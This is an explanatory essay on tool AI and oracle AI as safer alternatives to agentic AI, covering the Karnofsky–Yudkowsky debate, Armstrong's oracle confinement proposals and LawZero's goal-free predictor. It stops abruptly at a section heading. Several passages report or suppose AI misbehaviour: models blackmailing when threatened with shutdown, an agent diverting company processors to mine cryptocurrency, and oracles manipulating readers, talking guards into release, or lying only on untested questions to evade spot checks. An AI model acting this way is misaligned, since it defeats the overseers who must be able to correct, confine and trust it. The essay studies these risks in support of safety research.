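# Tool AI and oracle AI as alternatives to agentic AI: what they can and cannot guard against

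## What tool AI and oracle AI are, and the four dangers they are judged against

Tool AI and oracle AI are two proposed forms of advanced artificial intelligence that would inform people and leave them to act. Their advocates offer them as alternatives to AI agents, which select outputs or actions in order to bring about some outcome. A self-driving car is an agent because it steers and brakes to reach an address. A tool AI computes and displays information or a plan, and a person decides what to do with it. Grammarly, a writing assistant, is a tool in this sense because it suggests a rewording that the writer can accept or reject. Google Maps is another, and Holden Karnofsky used it as his example when he named tool AI in 2012. An oracle AI affects the world only by answering people's questions. A pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle.

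LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, says the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio attributes this partly to the commercial value of automating human tasks. Customers who pay to have a task done want software that does it, so arguing for tool and oracle AI now means opposing what the industry sells.

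A tool and an agent can differ by only one step. *Tools versus agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes both as first calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool writes its user a summary of the action, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well. A system capable of finding a terrible plan will find it in either case, and the tool is safer only because somebody reads the summary before anything happens.

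*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard definition of an oracle, an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. Writers use "tool" more loosely. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (Byrnes, 2019) applies it to oracles that do not improve themselves. *Serious Games* (2025), a taxonomy of AI types, applies it to any AI that serves specific human objectives without setting its own goals, including GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Some of these definitions concern what a system can do and others concern whether it has goals, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between the two.

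### Genies and sovereigns

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped oracles and tools with two other types of AI, genies and sovereigns. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a summary for a reading group, describes a genie as an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. One member of the group suggested industrial robots as present-day genies and automated trading systems as present-day sovereigns. Grace points out that, despite the grand name, an AI that held an office job without taking over anything would also be a sovereign.

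Bostrom thought that each of these types could more or less do the work of the others. Someone could ask an oracle how to build a machine and then follow its instructions, with much the same result as if a genie had built it. So he thought the types had roughly the same ultimate capabilities and differed in how people try to control them. He thought a genie looked more dangerous than an oracle, because anyone who wanted to confine a genie tightly might as well deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints, as with an oracle. But he warned that the ranking by safety is less obvious than it seems, partly because some of these systems would depend on a single human.

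Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a subtype of genie. A genie carries out limited tasks, and the entry counts answering a question as one of them. This classification assumes that the oracle has the goal of completing its task. Bostrom left open whether an oracle has goals. It might be a tool with none, or a full rational agent that can act only through its answers.

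### Lacking hands and lacking goals

Executive power is the ability to act directly in the world, such as by running code, spending money or moving machines. Agency is choosing outputs or actions to bring about an outcome. A system can have either without the other.

| | Can only inform people | Can act directly |
|---|---|---|
| No goals of its own | A bathroom scale; a predictor that prints probabilities | A spam filter that deletes mail; the same predictor, with wiring that lets its probabilities open and close valves |
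| Pursues goals | A chess engine that displays its moves; a superintelligent agent that can only send text | A chess-playing robot; an AI agent with an email account and a budget |

People tend to overlook the lower-left cell. A chess engine has no arms, yet it picks every move in order to win. A far more capable system with a bad goal and no arms could pursue that goal only by influencing the people who read its answers. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that a question-answering language model in contact with a persistent world is an agent whose actions consist of text. Such a model has less control and a narrower channel than a robot would, but they think fundamental safety problems remain.

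The upper-right cell contains a predictor connected to machinery. LawZero relies on this possibility when critics object that a system without goals would be useless. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) separates the question of who acts from the question of which component must stay free of goals. Ordinary program code around the predictor, known as a scaffold, can run searches, query databases and take steps under explicit rules, while the predictor supplies probabilities. The goals are then written in the code, where an auditor can read them. The paper acknowledges that developers who train the predictor itself on the consequences of such actions bring back the pressure towards goals that the design should exclude. Explicit goals can also be bad ones, and code that opens the wrong valve can harm people even if the predictor has no goals.

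People disagree about whether a very capable system could fit in the upper row. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in the essay *Dreams of Friendliness* that it could not. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, he reasoned that few of the many things a system could believe are correct, so some process must select the correct ones, and that process is already optimising for correct beliefs. More computing power would help it do so, and in the extreme case the oracle might convert everything outside its box into computing hardware, killing everyone in the course of improving an answer.

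The argument is weakest where it moves from selecting correct answers to planning in the world to get them. A calculator also selects the one correct sum from countless wrong ones, without trying to acquire hardware. Yudkowsky, however, had in mind a system that plans how to acquire knowledge and rewrites its own code. Such a system is much closer to planning in the world, because planning is already part of how it learns. The dispute therefore depends on whether developers can make a predictor very capable without having it direct its own learning.

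### Three parts of agency, each a matter of degree

A two-by-two table makes gradual differences look sharp. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which outlines LawZero's plan for a predictor trained to have no goals, breaks agency into three parts and treats each as a matter of degree.

A system's affordances are the actions open to it. A scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and execute code. A system's executive power is the part of its affordances that it can use without going through a person.

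Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that fits them. Fornasiere and colleagues test for it by asking whether a system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal, which they call breaking a symmetry. A chess engine does, because it ranks winning above losing. They contrast this with a classifier, a program that assigns items to categories, whose training rewards it according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right category. Under that rule the best policy is to report the true frequencies, so if one item in five of a certain appearance is defective, the classifier should report 20%. If the developers count every defective item double, the best report becomes 2 × 0.2 / (2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 33%, which favours "defective" for a reason unrelated to the evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues call this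 a preference, although it concerns what the program reports and not what happens in the world. Reports still affect the world once somebody acts on them.

Their other example is more relevant to current systems. A language model that has only learned the statistics of a body of human text has no goals as a predictor of that text. It can easily acquire goals through the scaffold around it, training to follow instructions, or reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for the results of its behaviour. Even sampling likely text from the model often produces agent-like behaviour, because the humans who wrote its training text were agents.

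Intelligence, the remaining part, covers learning, memory and reasoning. It makes a system's choices finer and better aimed, whatever they are aimed at.

On this account, a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and removing any one should substantially lower the risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had made the stronger claim that dangerous agency requires all three. LawZero plans to increase intelligence while keeping affordances narrow and goals absent. Fornasiere and colleagues support this plan with two limiting cases. A highly intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and a highly intelligent system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. Both statements seem right, but neither describes a system anyone would deploy. An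 oracle that people consult has at least one affordance, because they read its answers. A system with vast affordances and no goals still gets direction from its own errors or from the people and code that use it.

Other accounts break agency down differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) profiles systems from the Go program AlphaGo to a Waymo self-driving car by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Its treatment of autonomy includes how often and how strongly people direct the system, which LawZero's three parts leave out. Grace had already used human oversight and goal-directedness as the two axes in her reading of Bostrom. She noticed that the two tend to trade off, since the less a person directs a machine, the more it has to direct itself. Her exception was what she called an autonomous tool, such as an AI that reads scientific papers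 all day and writes accurate popular books without trying to achieve anything by them.

### What a safe design has to be safe against

People who call an AI design safe are often thinking of one particular danger. Four dangers recur in arguments over tool AI and oracle AI, and a design can deal fully with one without reducing the others.

Most of the technical work concerns the system's own hidden goals. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency from implicit agency. Engineers build explicit agency deliberately, for example with a loop that keeps prompting a model until a task is done. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that a system picks up in training without anyone specifying it. On LawZero's account, models begin to learn implicit agency by imitating text whose writers were pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning then strengthens it by rewarding coherent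 strategies. Researchers at Alibaba reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. In an Anthropic experiment, models from several companies had control of a fictional firm's email account and turned to blackmail when the scenario threatened them with shutdown.

LawZero concedes that the blackmail scenario was contrived and that Claude stopped once it was told to put ethical principles first. LawZero's view that such cases share a single root cause is an interpretation, and LawZero has a stake in it because it is building the proposed replacement. The Alibaba case is harder to dismiss because it happened outside any test.

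Owners can misuse an AI that works as intended, as Bostrom observed of oracles. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that their own design could be misused this way, so they want to restrict access to it and have a second copy of the system screen out questions such as how an expert chemist would synthesise LSD. Giving a system no goals doesn't prevent misuse and may make it worse, because a system without preferences has no preference against its owner's plans. After imagining a would-be dictator with a superintelligent oracle, Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented on Grace's summary, concluded that he would rather have a machine with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command.

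Another danger is unsafe AI that somebody else builds. Testing an oracle for hidden goals cannot reveal this danger, because it depends on what other people do. An honest oracle with no goals would get the same test results whether every other laboratory had also stopped at oracles or a rival was about to switch on an agent that its operators could not control.

The oracle can change that danger only if someone asks it something useful and can act on the answer in time. Arbital gives the example of a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. People might be able to build it, but nobody can see how to save the world with it. There is also little reason to expect rivals to hold back. Genewein and colleagues think powerful AI need not be agentic in principle, but they expect developers to keep being pushed towards full autonomy because human supervision is costly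 and slow. Eric Drexler proposes a world of narrow AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence*. According to *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex, he too assumes that someone will eventually build a self-improving general agent, and he hopes the services will by then be good enough to help people cope with it.

Unknown unknowns, dangers that the people in charge have not thought of and so do not ask about, are a problem for any system that waits for questions. Bostrom's genies could describe their actions in advance, but Grace explains why such a preview might not help. A short summary must leave out most of the future, so the machine has to pick out the detail that would horrify its user. It can do that only if it already has some indication that the detail matters. A machine with a mistaken model of human values, and no indication of where the mistakes are, will omit the detail without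 any intent to deceive. A tool's summary of a plan can omit important details for the same reason.

Some features that make a predictor safe in itself also leave this gap open. Fornasiere and colleagues consider two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Their system would average over both and have no drive to run the experiment that would decide between them. This keeps it from behaving like an agent, but it also leaves the search for new dangers to people. Automated checks do not easily close the gap either. Genewein and colleagues note that automated evaluators mostly cover behaviour their designers anticipated. They also note that in incidents during 2026, groups of agents under strong pressure to reach a goal found ways of behaving that the evaluator could barely detect. A second AI watching the first has the same limitation, to the extent that somebody had to decide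 beforehand what it should watch for.

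## Karnofsky's planning tool and Yudkowsky's reply

A tool AI's safety depends on a person reading its output before anyone acts on it. In 2012, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about how much protection this provides. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The institute expected somebody to build a superintelligent agent, and it wanted a theory of how to make that agent "Friendly", meaning that its goals would be compatible with human ones. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked the simpler option of building a tool AI.

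### The emails with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky first tried the idea on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains notes of their call and six weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky began by arguing that a computer able to calculate how the world would respond to different actions could report the results and do nothing more. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself could do harm, for instance if the machine turned the planet into computing hardware to check its answer.

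Karnofsky compared prediction to arithmetic. Once people worked out how to make a machine add, machines surpassed them at it almost immediately, without having to rewrite their own code. He argued that if researchers understood well enough how people turn data into predictions, they could run that procedure on better hardware and get a superhuman predictor the same way. He wrote the design as two lines of code, one to compute a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, and one to print it.

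Tallinn replied that anybody could attach a trivial "master" program to such a predictor. His example was a loop that repeatedly asks the predictor which internet packets to send to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, then sends them. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a mad master program, and thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people keep checks on him. Karnofsky and Tallinn therefore agreed, a year before the public debate, that this design does not protect anyone from its owner.

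### The program, line by line

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle any intellectual task. On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky sent Tallinn a fuller sketch of what he called the Google Maps AGI.

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a scoring rule, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that fit the request better. Karnofsky assumed no more than a human-quality grasp of what the user means.
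2. A loop goes through `$all_possible_actions`, a fixed list, one action at a time.
3. `prediction_function($action, $data)` works out what would follow from the action. The data set is also fixed, and larger than any human could process.
4. `utility_function($action_outcome)` scores the predicted outcome.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the program stores this action as the new leader.
6. After the loop ends, `report($leading_action)` displays the leader, broken into its parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

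Suppose a driver asks a program for the quickest route to an airport, and the program scores each route by its journey time with a minus sign. The coast road takes 42 minutes and scores −42. The motorway takes 35 minutes and scores −35, so it replaces the coast road as the leading option. The back roads take 51 minutes and score −51, so the motorway stays in the lead. The program displays the motorway but does not drive the car. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, and added that only the prediction function had to do anything that existing people and computers could not.

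Tallinn focused on the prediction function. By June the two had agreed to discuss a machine that outperforms the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming, and he compared the function to a rug under which they had swept every hard problem. He had already asked what an oracle would do with a really difficult question, such as whether a given program ever halts, and what would guarantee that its effort to answer had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky offered no mechanism that would guarantee this. He pointed out that people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that computers routinely evaluate complicated formulas without interfering in the world. This answer works well for a formula written in advance, but less well for a program that has to choose how to continue its search.

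Karnofsky and Tallinn's discussion ended in a disagreement over probabilities. Tallinn took Karnofsky to be at least 99% confident that the first AGI would be a planning tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but close enough. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below 1% once he weighed further evidence. Much of the doubt concerns which kind of AGI people would build first and what they would do with it afterwards, so his estimate is little evidence about whether the tool's design is sound.

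### The critique of May 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He began with the institute's goal of building a Friendly agent. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that the agent was Friendly, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched it on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the result.

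Karnofsky's alternative rested on a contrast between tools and agents. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays the calculation. He believed that in nearly all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from what follows it, and so could choose which kind of program to write. For example, IBM's Watson answered aloud when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

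Karnofsky distinguished his planning tool from the oracles that the institute had discussed, which were agents either locked in a box against their will or carefully built to want to be helpful. He called it a category error to say that a tool wants anything. A tool might misread a question and rank a bad plan first, but he saw no reason to expect it to display the plan in a deliberately misleading way. People could also use the tool for experiments, looking at the plans that a scoring rule produced before anybody gave that rule to an agent.

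Many people had told Karnofsky that an AGI would have to come from a program rewriting itself, and that such a program would inevitably be an agent. He answered that the rewriting could run for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving a new tool. Others feared that a tool would gather data on its own. He replied that the data set D is fixed, and that if more data would help, the tool can display a proposal to collect it. He added that programmers could later drop the human review for types of proposal that had proved safe. This may be cautious engineering, as he intended, but each review they drop also gives the program a little more power to act without human approval.

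Karnofsky wrote only briefly about the danger of other people's AI. He argued that anyone who launched an agent to outrun rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution, and so would be unlikely to apply the institute's theory. His remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This means that the tool design does nothing about this danger by itself. The institute's theory had the same weakness, so his reply to the institute is reasonable, but he did not work out whether a tool could help enforce those measures.

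### Four parts without an explanation

Yudkowsky replied in June 2012. He did not claim that a planning tool was impossible, and he allowed that it might be the right suggestion. But he objected that "just make suggestions" describes a machine in English, and that the hazards become visible only when someone tries to write the mathematics. Taking Karnofsky's pseudocode at face value, he counted four components that it names without explaining: the understanding of what the user wants, the model of the world, the search for plans, and the explanation to the user.

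Yudkowsky's point is easiest to see in the search. Karnofsky's loop tries every possible action, which Google Maps does not do even for roads. A standard method called A* estimates how far each partial route still has to go and extends the most promising one. A faster variant, weighted A*, guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best. With a factor of 1.5, a program may return a 60-minute drive when a 40-minute one exists. For a request such as "cure this disease", there are far too many possible plans to try, and nobody has a dependable estimate of how close a half-finished plan is to success. The program will return some good plan that its search method can easily reach. That plan will depend partly on the scoring rule and partly on the search algorithm, so a user who checks only the scoring rule will miss the algorithm's influence.

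Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue against the idea that a tool could just run a human prediction procedure on faster hardware. By his account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did it by inventing new algorithms and running them. A tool that did better than humanity on problems like this would have to do original computer science and write its own code. The example weakens Karnofsky's analogy with arithmetic, because nobody has a fixed procedure for invention that could be copied onto a chip. It is weaker evidence that such a tool would be dangerous. A program can write and run code in a sealed computation, and one reader noted that automated theorem provers had already found results that humans had not, without rewriting themselves.

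A planning tool may also be unable to explain its recommendation in a way that people can check. If a user asks Deep Blue, the chess computer, why he should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions, each scored by a formula. In Yudkowsky's example, a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, and no human could confirm by reasoning that the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could still make the protein and test it on cells and then on animals. These tests would show whether the protein does what the tool predicted, though they could easily miss an effect that nobody was looking for. A plan for a whole economy cannot be tested this way because it can run only once.

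Yudkowsky also defended the institute's work, arguing that an agent and a planning tool would be much more alike inside than outside. Each, he said, must model the world and find the user within that model, and the same specialists would have to get this right. He also doubted that software is advisory by nature, since factory robots move without first suggesting each movement. Karnofsky had complained that the institute had never published a case against tools, and Yudkowsky replied by listing eminent researchers who had never thought of tool AI as the obvious solution. This may excuse the institute's silence, but it is not evidence about whether tools are safe.

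### The cheapest way to be rid of a disease

After the tool's users have had to take enough of its answers on faith, they will want it to produce only plans they can understand. Yudkowsky expected problems to begin at that point, and he borrowed an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks how to get rid of his disease most cheaply. The machine answers that he can't, that he will soon die whatever he does, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will read this, despair and kill himself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

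If the designers score the machine on the accuracy of the patient's beliefs, this answer scores well. He believes he will die soon, and he does. His belief comes true only because he read the answer, but the score doesn't depend on why a belief comes true.

The designers might instead score the machine on whether the patient recovers, which is a better definition of a good outcome. The suicide then scores badly, but accuracy no longer affects the score. If the patient would refuse a painful treatment on hearing the real odds, the machine scores higher by displaying false odds that lead him to accept it. He may even be glad of this afterwards, but he has lost the ability to decide, and his approval is no longer a check against mistakes in the definition of a good outcome.

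Scoring the patient's happiness is no better, because the easiest way to raise the score may be to persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky argued that each natural way to score an explanation rewards some way of manipulating its reader, though he did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

Karnofsky's program would not give Viliam_Bur's answer, because its `report` line comes after the loop. The loop scores what would happen if somebody carried out each action, not what would happen if somebody read about it. Asked the same question, the program might well rank suicide first, at a cost of zero. The patient would be appalled and add the condition that he must stay alive, much as a driver tells Google Maps to use a different road. Karnofsky and Tallinn had discussed this kind of correction.

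So the example matters only if a program chooses its wording by comparing how different explanations would affect the reader. Yudkowsky thought a program would have to do this. A fixed routine can display a route because a route is a line on a map. Nobody has a fixed routine that turns an arbitrary plan for curing cancer into something a doctor can judge, so some process must decide what to mention, and that process needs its own way to score the possible explanations. His argument is persuasive for plans too complex for their readers to follow, but much less so for plans that a competent person can follow from a list of steps.

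### Plans that nobody abandons halfway

Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents*. The most effective plan will usually look like a list of laboratories to fund, emails to send and commands to type, rather than "kill all humans", so the user depends entirely on the summary. Suppose the rule for a good summary is that people in the future will agree it was good. A plan to lobotomise everybody, summarised as "cure all humans", could satisfy that rule because nobody would be left to object. The designers can't use the tool to settle the rule either. They could ask it for many summaries and choose the best, but they would need to know what was being summarised to make that choice. They can practise on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong considered better than nothing but not much of a security measure.

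Armstrong's more original argument is that a planning tool will rank highest the plans that people will not want to stop until it is too late. Imagine a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could carry it out itself, but a tool has to rely on people, who would grow suspicious after two murders and give up. The plan would therefore fail to achieve its goal and drop down the tool's list.

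The strength of this argument depends on what the program predicts. Suppose one plan would score 100 if people finished it, but they will abandon it nine times out of ten, for a score of zero. Another plan scores 60, and nobody abandons it. If the program assumes people will complete every plan, it ranks the 100-point plan first, and people will probably abandon it. If the program forecasts what people will actually do, the 100-point plan is worth only 10 on average, and the 60-point plan ranks first. Forecasting makes sense for ordinary purposes, since a plan that people give up halfway is a bad plan. But it also filters out the harmful plans that people would recognize in time and keeps those whose harm appears late.

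Two readers of *Tools versus agents* debated this in the comments. One argued that a tool correctly reports which plans would make P large without trying to make P large itself, so it gains nothing by presenting them seductively. The other replied that this holds only if P does not depend on how people react to seeing the plan. The same commenter found the forecasting version somewhat reassuring, because operators would reject a plan to kill everyone, so the program would have no reason to propose it. These points all seem right, and together they make Armstrong's conclusion conditional. Designers have to keep the reader's reactions out of the score, but doing so makes the tool less useful the more its plans depend on human cooperation.

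Another of his observations holds even if they manage it. A superintelligent machine is among the most useful resources its owners have, so the best plans will tend to use it. Those plans may involve building an agent, removing the tool's restrictions, or consulting it at every stage. This can happen even if the tool has no preferences.

Armstrong's readers also accused him of assuming an opaque machine, when Karnofsky had asked for one whose reasoning people could inspect. They gave the example of a spam filter, whose workings programmers understand even though nobody can interpret every number inside it. A machine-learning practitioner in the thread replied that nearly everything else in his field was harder to interpret than a simple spam filter. Later developments support him, since the most capable systems since then have been large neural networks, whose builders cannot read a plan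 off the internal numbers.

### How much of the space the reply covered

The best objection to Yudkowsky came from a reader who thought he had answered the wrong question. Karnofsky had used "tool AI" for a vast range of possible systems, and Yudkowsky had dismissed the whole range after showing that some very powerful ones would be dangerous. When asked how they knew that the dangerous systems were only a small part of the range, the reader answered that it was up to Yudkowsky to show that every interestingly powerful tool is secretly an agent. Yudkowsky's key premise, that a tool must do original research and write its own code, applies to machines that beat humanity at problems like the Rubik's Cube, but not to Google Maps, an existing tool that does neither. Another reader pictured thousands of teams writing narrow programs that work together with people in between, much as Drexler later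 proposed.

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that Karnofsky himself had described a very powerful tool. In the emails, the planning tool was supposed to be able to devise superweapons and cure every disease, and the critique presented it as a rival to a superintelligent agent. A tool good enough to make the institute's work unnecessary would probably fall in the range that Yudkowsky attacked. One as limited as a route planner would be safe, but it would not stop somebody else from building the dangerous machine. Neither man closely examined the many systems in between, which would be better than any specialist at finding a plan but not at hiding a flaw in one.

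Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more precise proposal. He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that maximises reward with unlimited computing power. His version would compute AIXI's best policy, print it through a fixed routine with no goal of its own, and answer questions about how the policy would affect particular things. It would contain no code to carry out the policy. Users would inspect, adjust and rerun the tool until the policy looked safe.

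Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts its future inputs by adding up a huge number of programs, none of which has to represent the world in terms a person would recognise, so there would be nothing legible to print. The question-and-answer feature has another problem, because "What will this do to X?" means "What will it do to X that I care about?", and the program needs information about what that is. Suppose one plan saves a grandmother from a burning house but destroys her music collection, while another saves both. A program without the information that music matters will not mention the difference, much as Bostrom's genie could leave the crucial detail out of its preview, and a program that lists every consequence will never finish. Keeping the reader's reactions out of the score does not help with this.

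Karnofsky replied that Google Maps also calculates in a way that no driver could follow, yet its map shows drivers what they need. Yudkowsky pointed to the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations would be far harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good interfaces for understanding it, and asked for detailed examples of existing software where the tool approach had failed and programmers had needed proof in advance. One reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code. Trial and error would be too harmful in those fields, but people build such software to meet a specification, and a tool's users are often trying to discover what they want.

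The commenter AlexMennen proposed a planning program that would not need to persuade its user. It would plan inside a model of the world in which a stand-in who always does as he is told replaces the user, so tricking him would achieve nothing. If drugs were the quickest way to make him happy, the plan would openly tell him to take drugs, and the real user could refuse. Yudkowsky called the suggestion ingenious in a certain sense, though not Karnofsky's, and asked how the program would report the actions and the reasons for them. Another reader noted that the easiest instruction for a perfectly obedient person is "be happy". The proposal does remove the incentive to deceive, but its plans are made for the stand-in rather than the real user.

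Karnofsky showed that programmers can often leave out the step that executes a plan, which prevents any harm that would have happened before a human reviewed it, but he did not show that human review is enough. Yudkowsky and Armstrong showed that review protects people less as plans become harder to follow, and hardly at all once the program chooses its words for their effect on the reader. They did not show that a powerful tool must choose them that way. Yudkowsky's offer to find the fatal flaw in any specification brought to him proves nothing about specifications that nobody has written. He also admitted in his reply that he had made little progress in stating precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion. Without a precise account of that gain, Karnofsky could call a tool far safer than an agent and Armstrong could call it only slightly safer, but neither had a way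 to measure the difference.

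## An oracle confined to answering questions

Karnofsky said that his planning tool would want nothing. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published in *Minds and Machines* in June 2012, considers a worse case. It examines how safe an AI far more intelligent than any human, and possibly with disastrous goals, would be if it could only answer questions. The paper and Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, discuss the same precautions. Some limit what the oracle can do, some try to shape what it wants, and others try to catch it behaving badly.

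### Walls, motives and checks

Physical isolation is the simplest precaution. The oracle would be kept in a sealed room, without robot arms and away from anything with moving parts. Armstrong also suggested a concrete bunker and explosives that a guard could set off. He preferred crude barriers to sophisticated ones because a clever program might find a flaw in an electronic lock, and a wall has no software to exploit. Engineers already understand these measures well. With them in place, the oracle could affect the world only through its answers, which it must give to be of any use.

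The oracle's keepers can also restrict its input and output. Armstrong thought it would be very useful to limit answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". He also suggested resetting the oracle after each question, which rules out certain long-term plans, and running it inside layers of simulated computers. He expected less from restricting its input, because any question reveals something about the person asking it and nobody can work out how much a superintelligence would infer from it.

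Armstrong thought that research on the oracle's motives had the most to offer. People know roughly how they want it to behave: stay in the box, tell the truth and not plot against them. They need to find motives that would produce this behaviour. Training the oracle with rewards is the easiest method, but nobody can be sure what motives it has learned. Writing out exactly what it should value is far harder, but easier to check afterwards. Explicit rules fall in between, and even simple ones need difficult definitions. For example, a rule about what the oracle may do has to cover the machine, any copy of its code, slightly altered copies, and any other program that behaves the same way.

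Keepers who cannot be sure of the oracle's motives need a way to catch it lying. Armstrong proposed asking questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then checking a random selection of the answers. The keepers have to choose which answers to check afterwards, because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might be honest only on those. If they check 1,000 answers and find nothing wrong, the oracle probably gives fewer than 3 false answers per 1,000, since at that rate the sample would contain at least one about 95% of the time. But an oracle might lie only once in 10,000 answers, on the question that matters most, and checking 1,000 of those answers gives a one-in-ten chance of finding the lie. The method also cannot cover questions that people cannot answer themselves, which are the best reason to want a superintelligent oracle.

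### Safer, and still dangerous

One of Armstrong's two main reasons for building an oracle anyway was that it is strictly safer than a general AI, because confinement removes many ways for it to do harm. This is true if we compare the same machine with and without the box. It may be false in practice if people trust the box enough to build a more powerful machine than they otherwise would, or to follow the oracle's advice without checking it. Confining one machine also doesn't stop another developer from releasing an unconfined one.

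His other reason was that a safe oracle is easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build their own values into an autonomous AI, and each would think the others' versions unsafe. All of them could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Describing a group's values in full takes a great deal of information, and Armstrong estimated from the amount required that a safe autonomous AI was many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle. The length of a description is a poor measure of engineering difficulty, and he asked readers not to take the estimate too literally. Answering accurately also involves values. As Yudkowsky's example of the music collection showed, even an accurate answer to an open question has to leave most things out, and the choice of what to omit depends on somebody's values.

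Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. A hostile oracle could mislead its readers, and society might come to depend on it so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off. Armstrong cited role-playing games as evidence that a guard can be persuaded through text. In these games, Yudkowsky pretended to be a confined AI and talked three of five guards into releasing him, although each would have earned $10 by refusing. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence of how trained guards would act if they believed that lives depended on them, but a superintelligence would presumably be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

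### Twenty yes-or-no answers

Limiting an oracle's answers reduces its influence by a calculable amount. Suppose a chemist has a list of 1,048,576 compounds and wants the one that works best against a parasite. She asks the oracle whether it is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. Each answer halves the list, so after 20 answers one compound is left, because 2^20 = 1,048,576.

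An honest oracle will lead the chemist to the best compound, but a dishonest one can lead her to any compound on the list, including the one that best serves its own goals. In general, *k* yes-or-no answers can select any one of 2^*k* possibilities, whether the person fixes the questions in advance or chooses each one after hearing the previous answer. The chemist can't reduce the oracle's influence without making her search less useful, because both come from the same 20 answers.

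Small changes in the permitted answers can greatly increase how much an oracle conveys. If it can answer "undetermined" as well as "yes" or "no", 13 answers are enough to pick one option from more than a million, since 3^13 = 1,594,323. Armstrong also considered letting the oracle give the first three figures of a probability, such as 0.372. That allows about a thousand different answers, so two answers are enough to pick one option from about a million.

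The limit protects people best when they can examine every possible outcome beforehand. Five yes-or-no answers lead to one of 32 plans, and a committee could read all 32 and reject any it found unacceptable, but it could not do this with a million. The stakes can be high even when there are few options, since a single false "yes" to the question of whether a vaccine is safe could kill many people. Armstrong accepted that short answers would slow an attempt at manipulation without preventing it, since the oracle could still push human development in a particular direction through its answers.

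Short answers also make another of his precautions less effective. He suggested putting the same question to several differently built oracles that could not communicate, because oracles with different motives would be unlikely to invent the same lie. This works well if the question is which of a million compounds to make, but if there are only two possible answers, any two oracles that lie will give the same wrong one. Later designs, known as low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles, combine limits like these with changes to what the oracle is rewarded for.

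### How far text can move people

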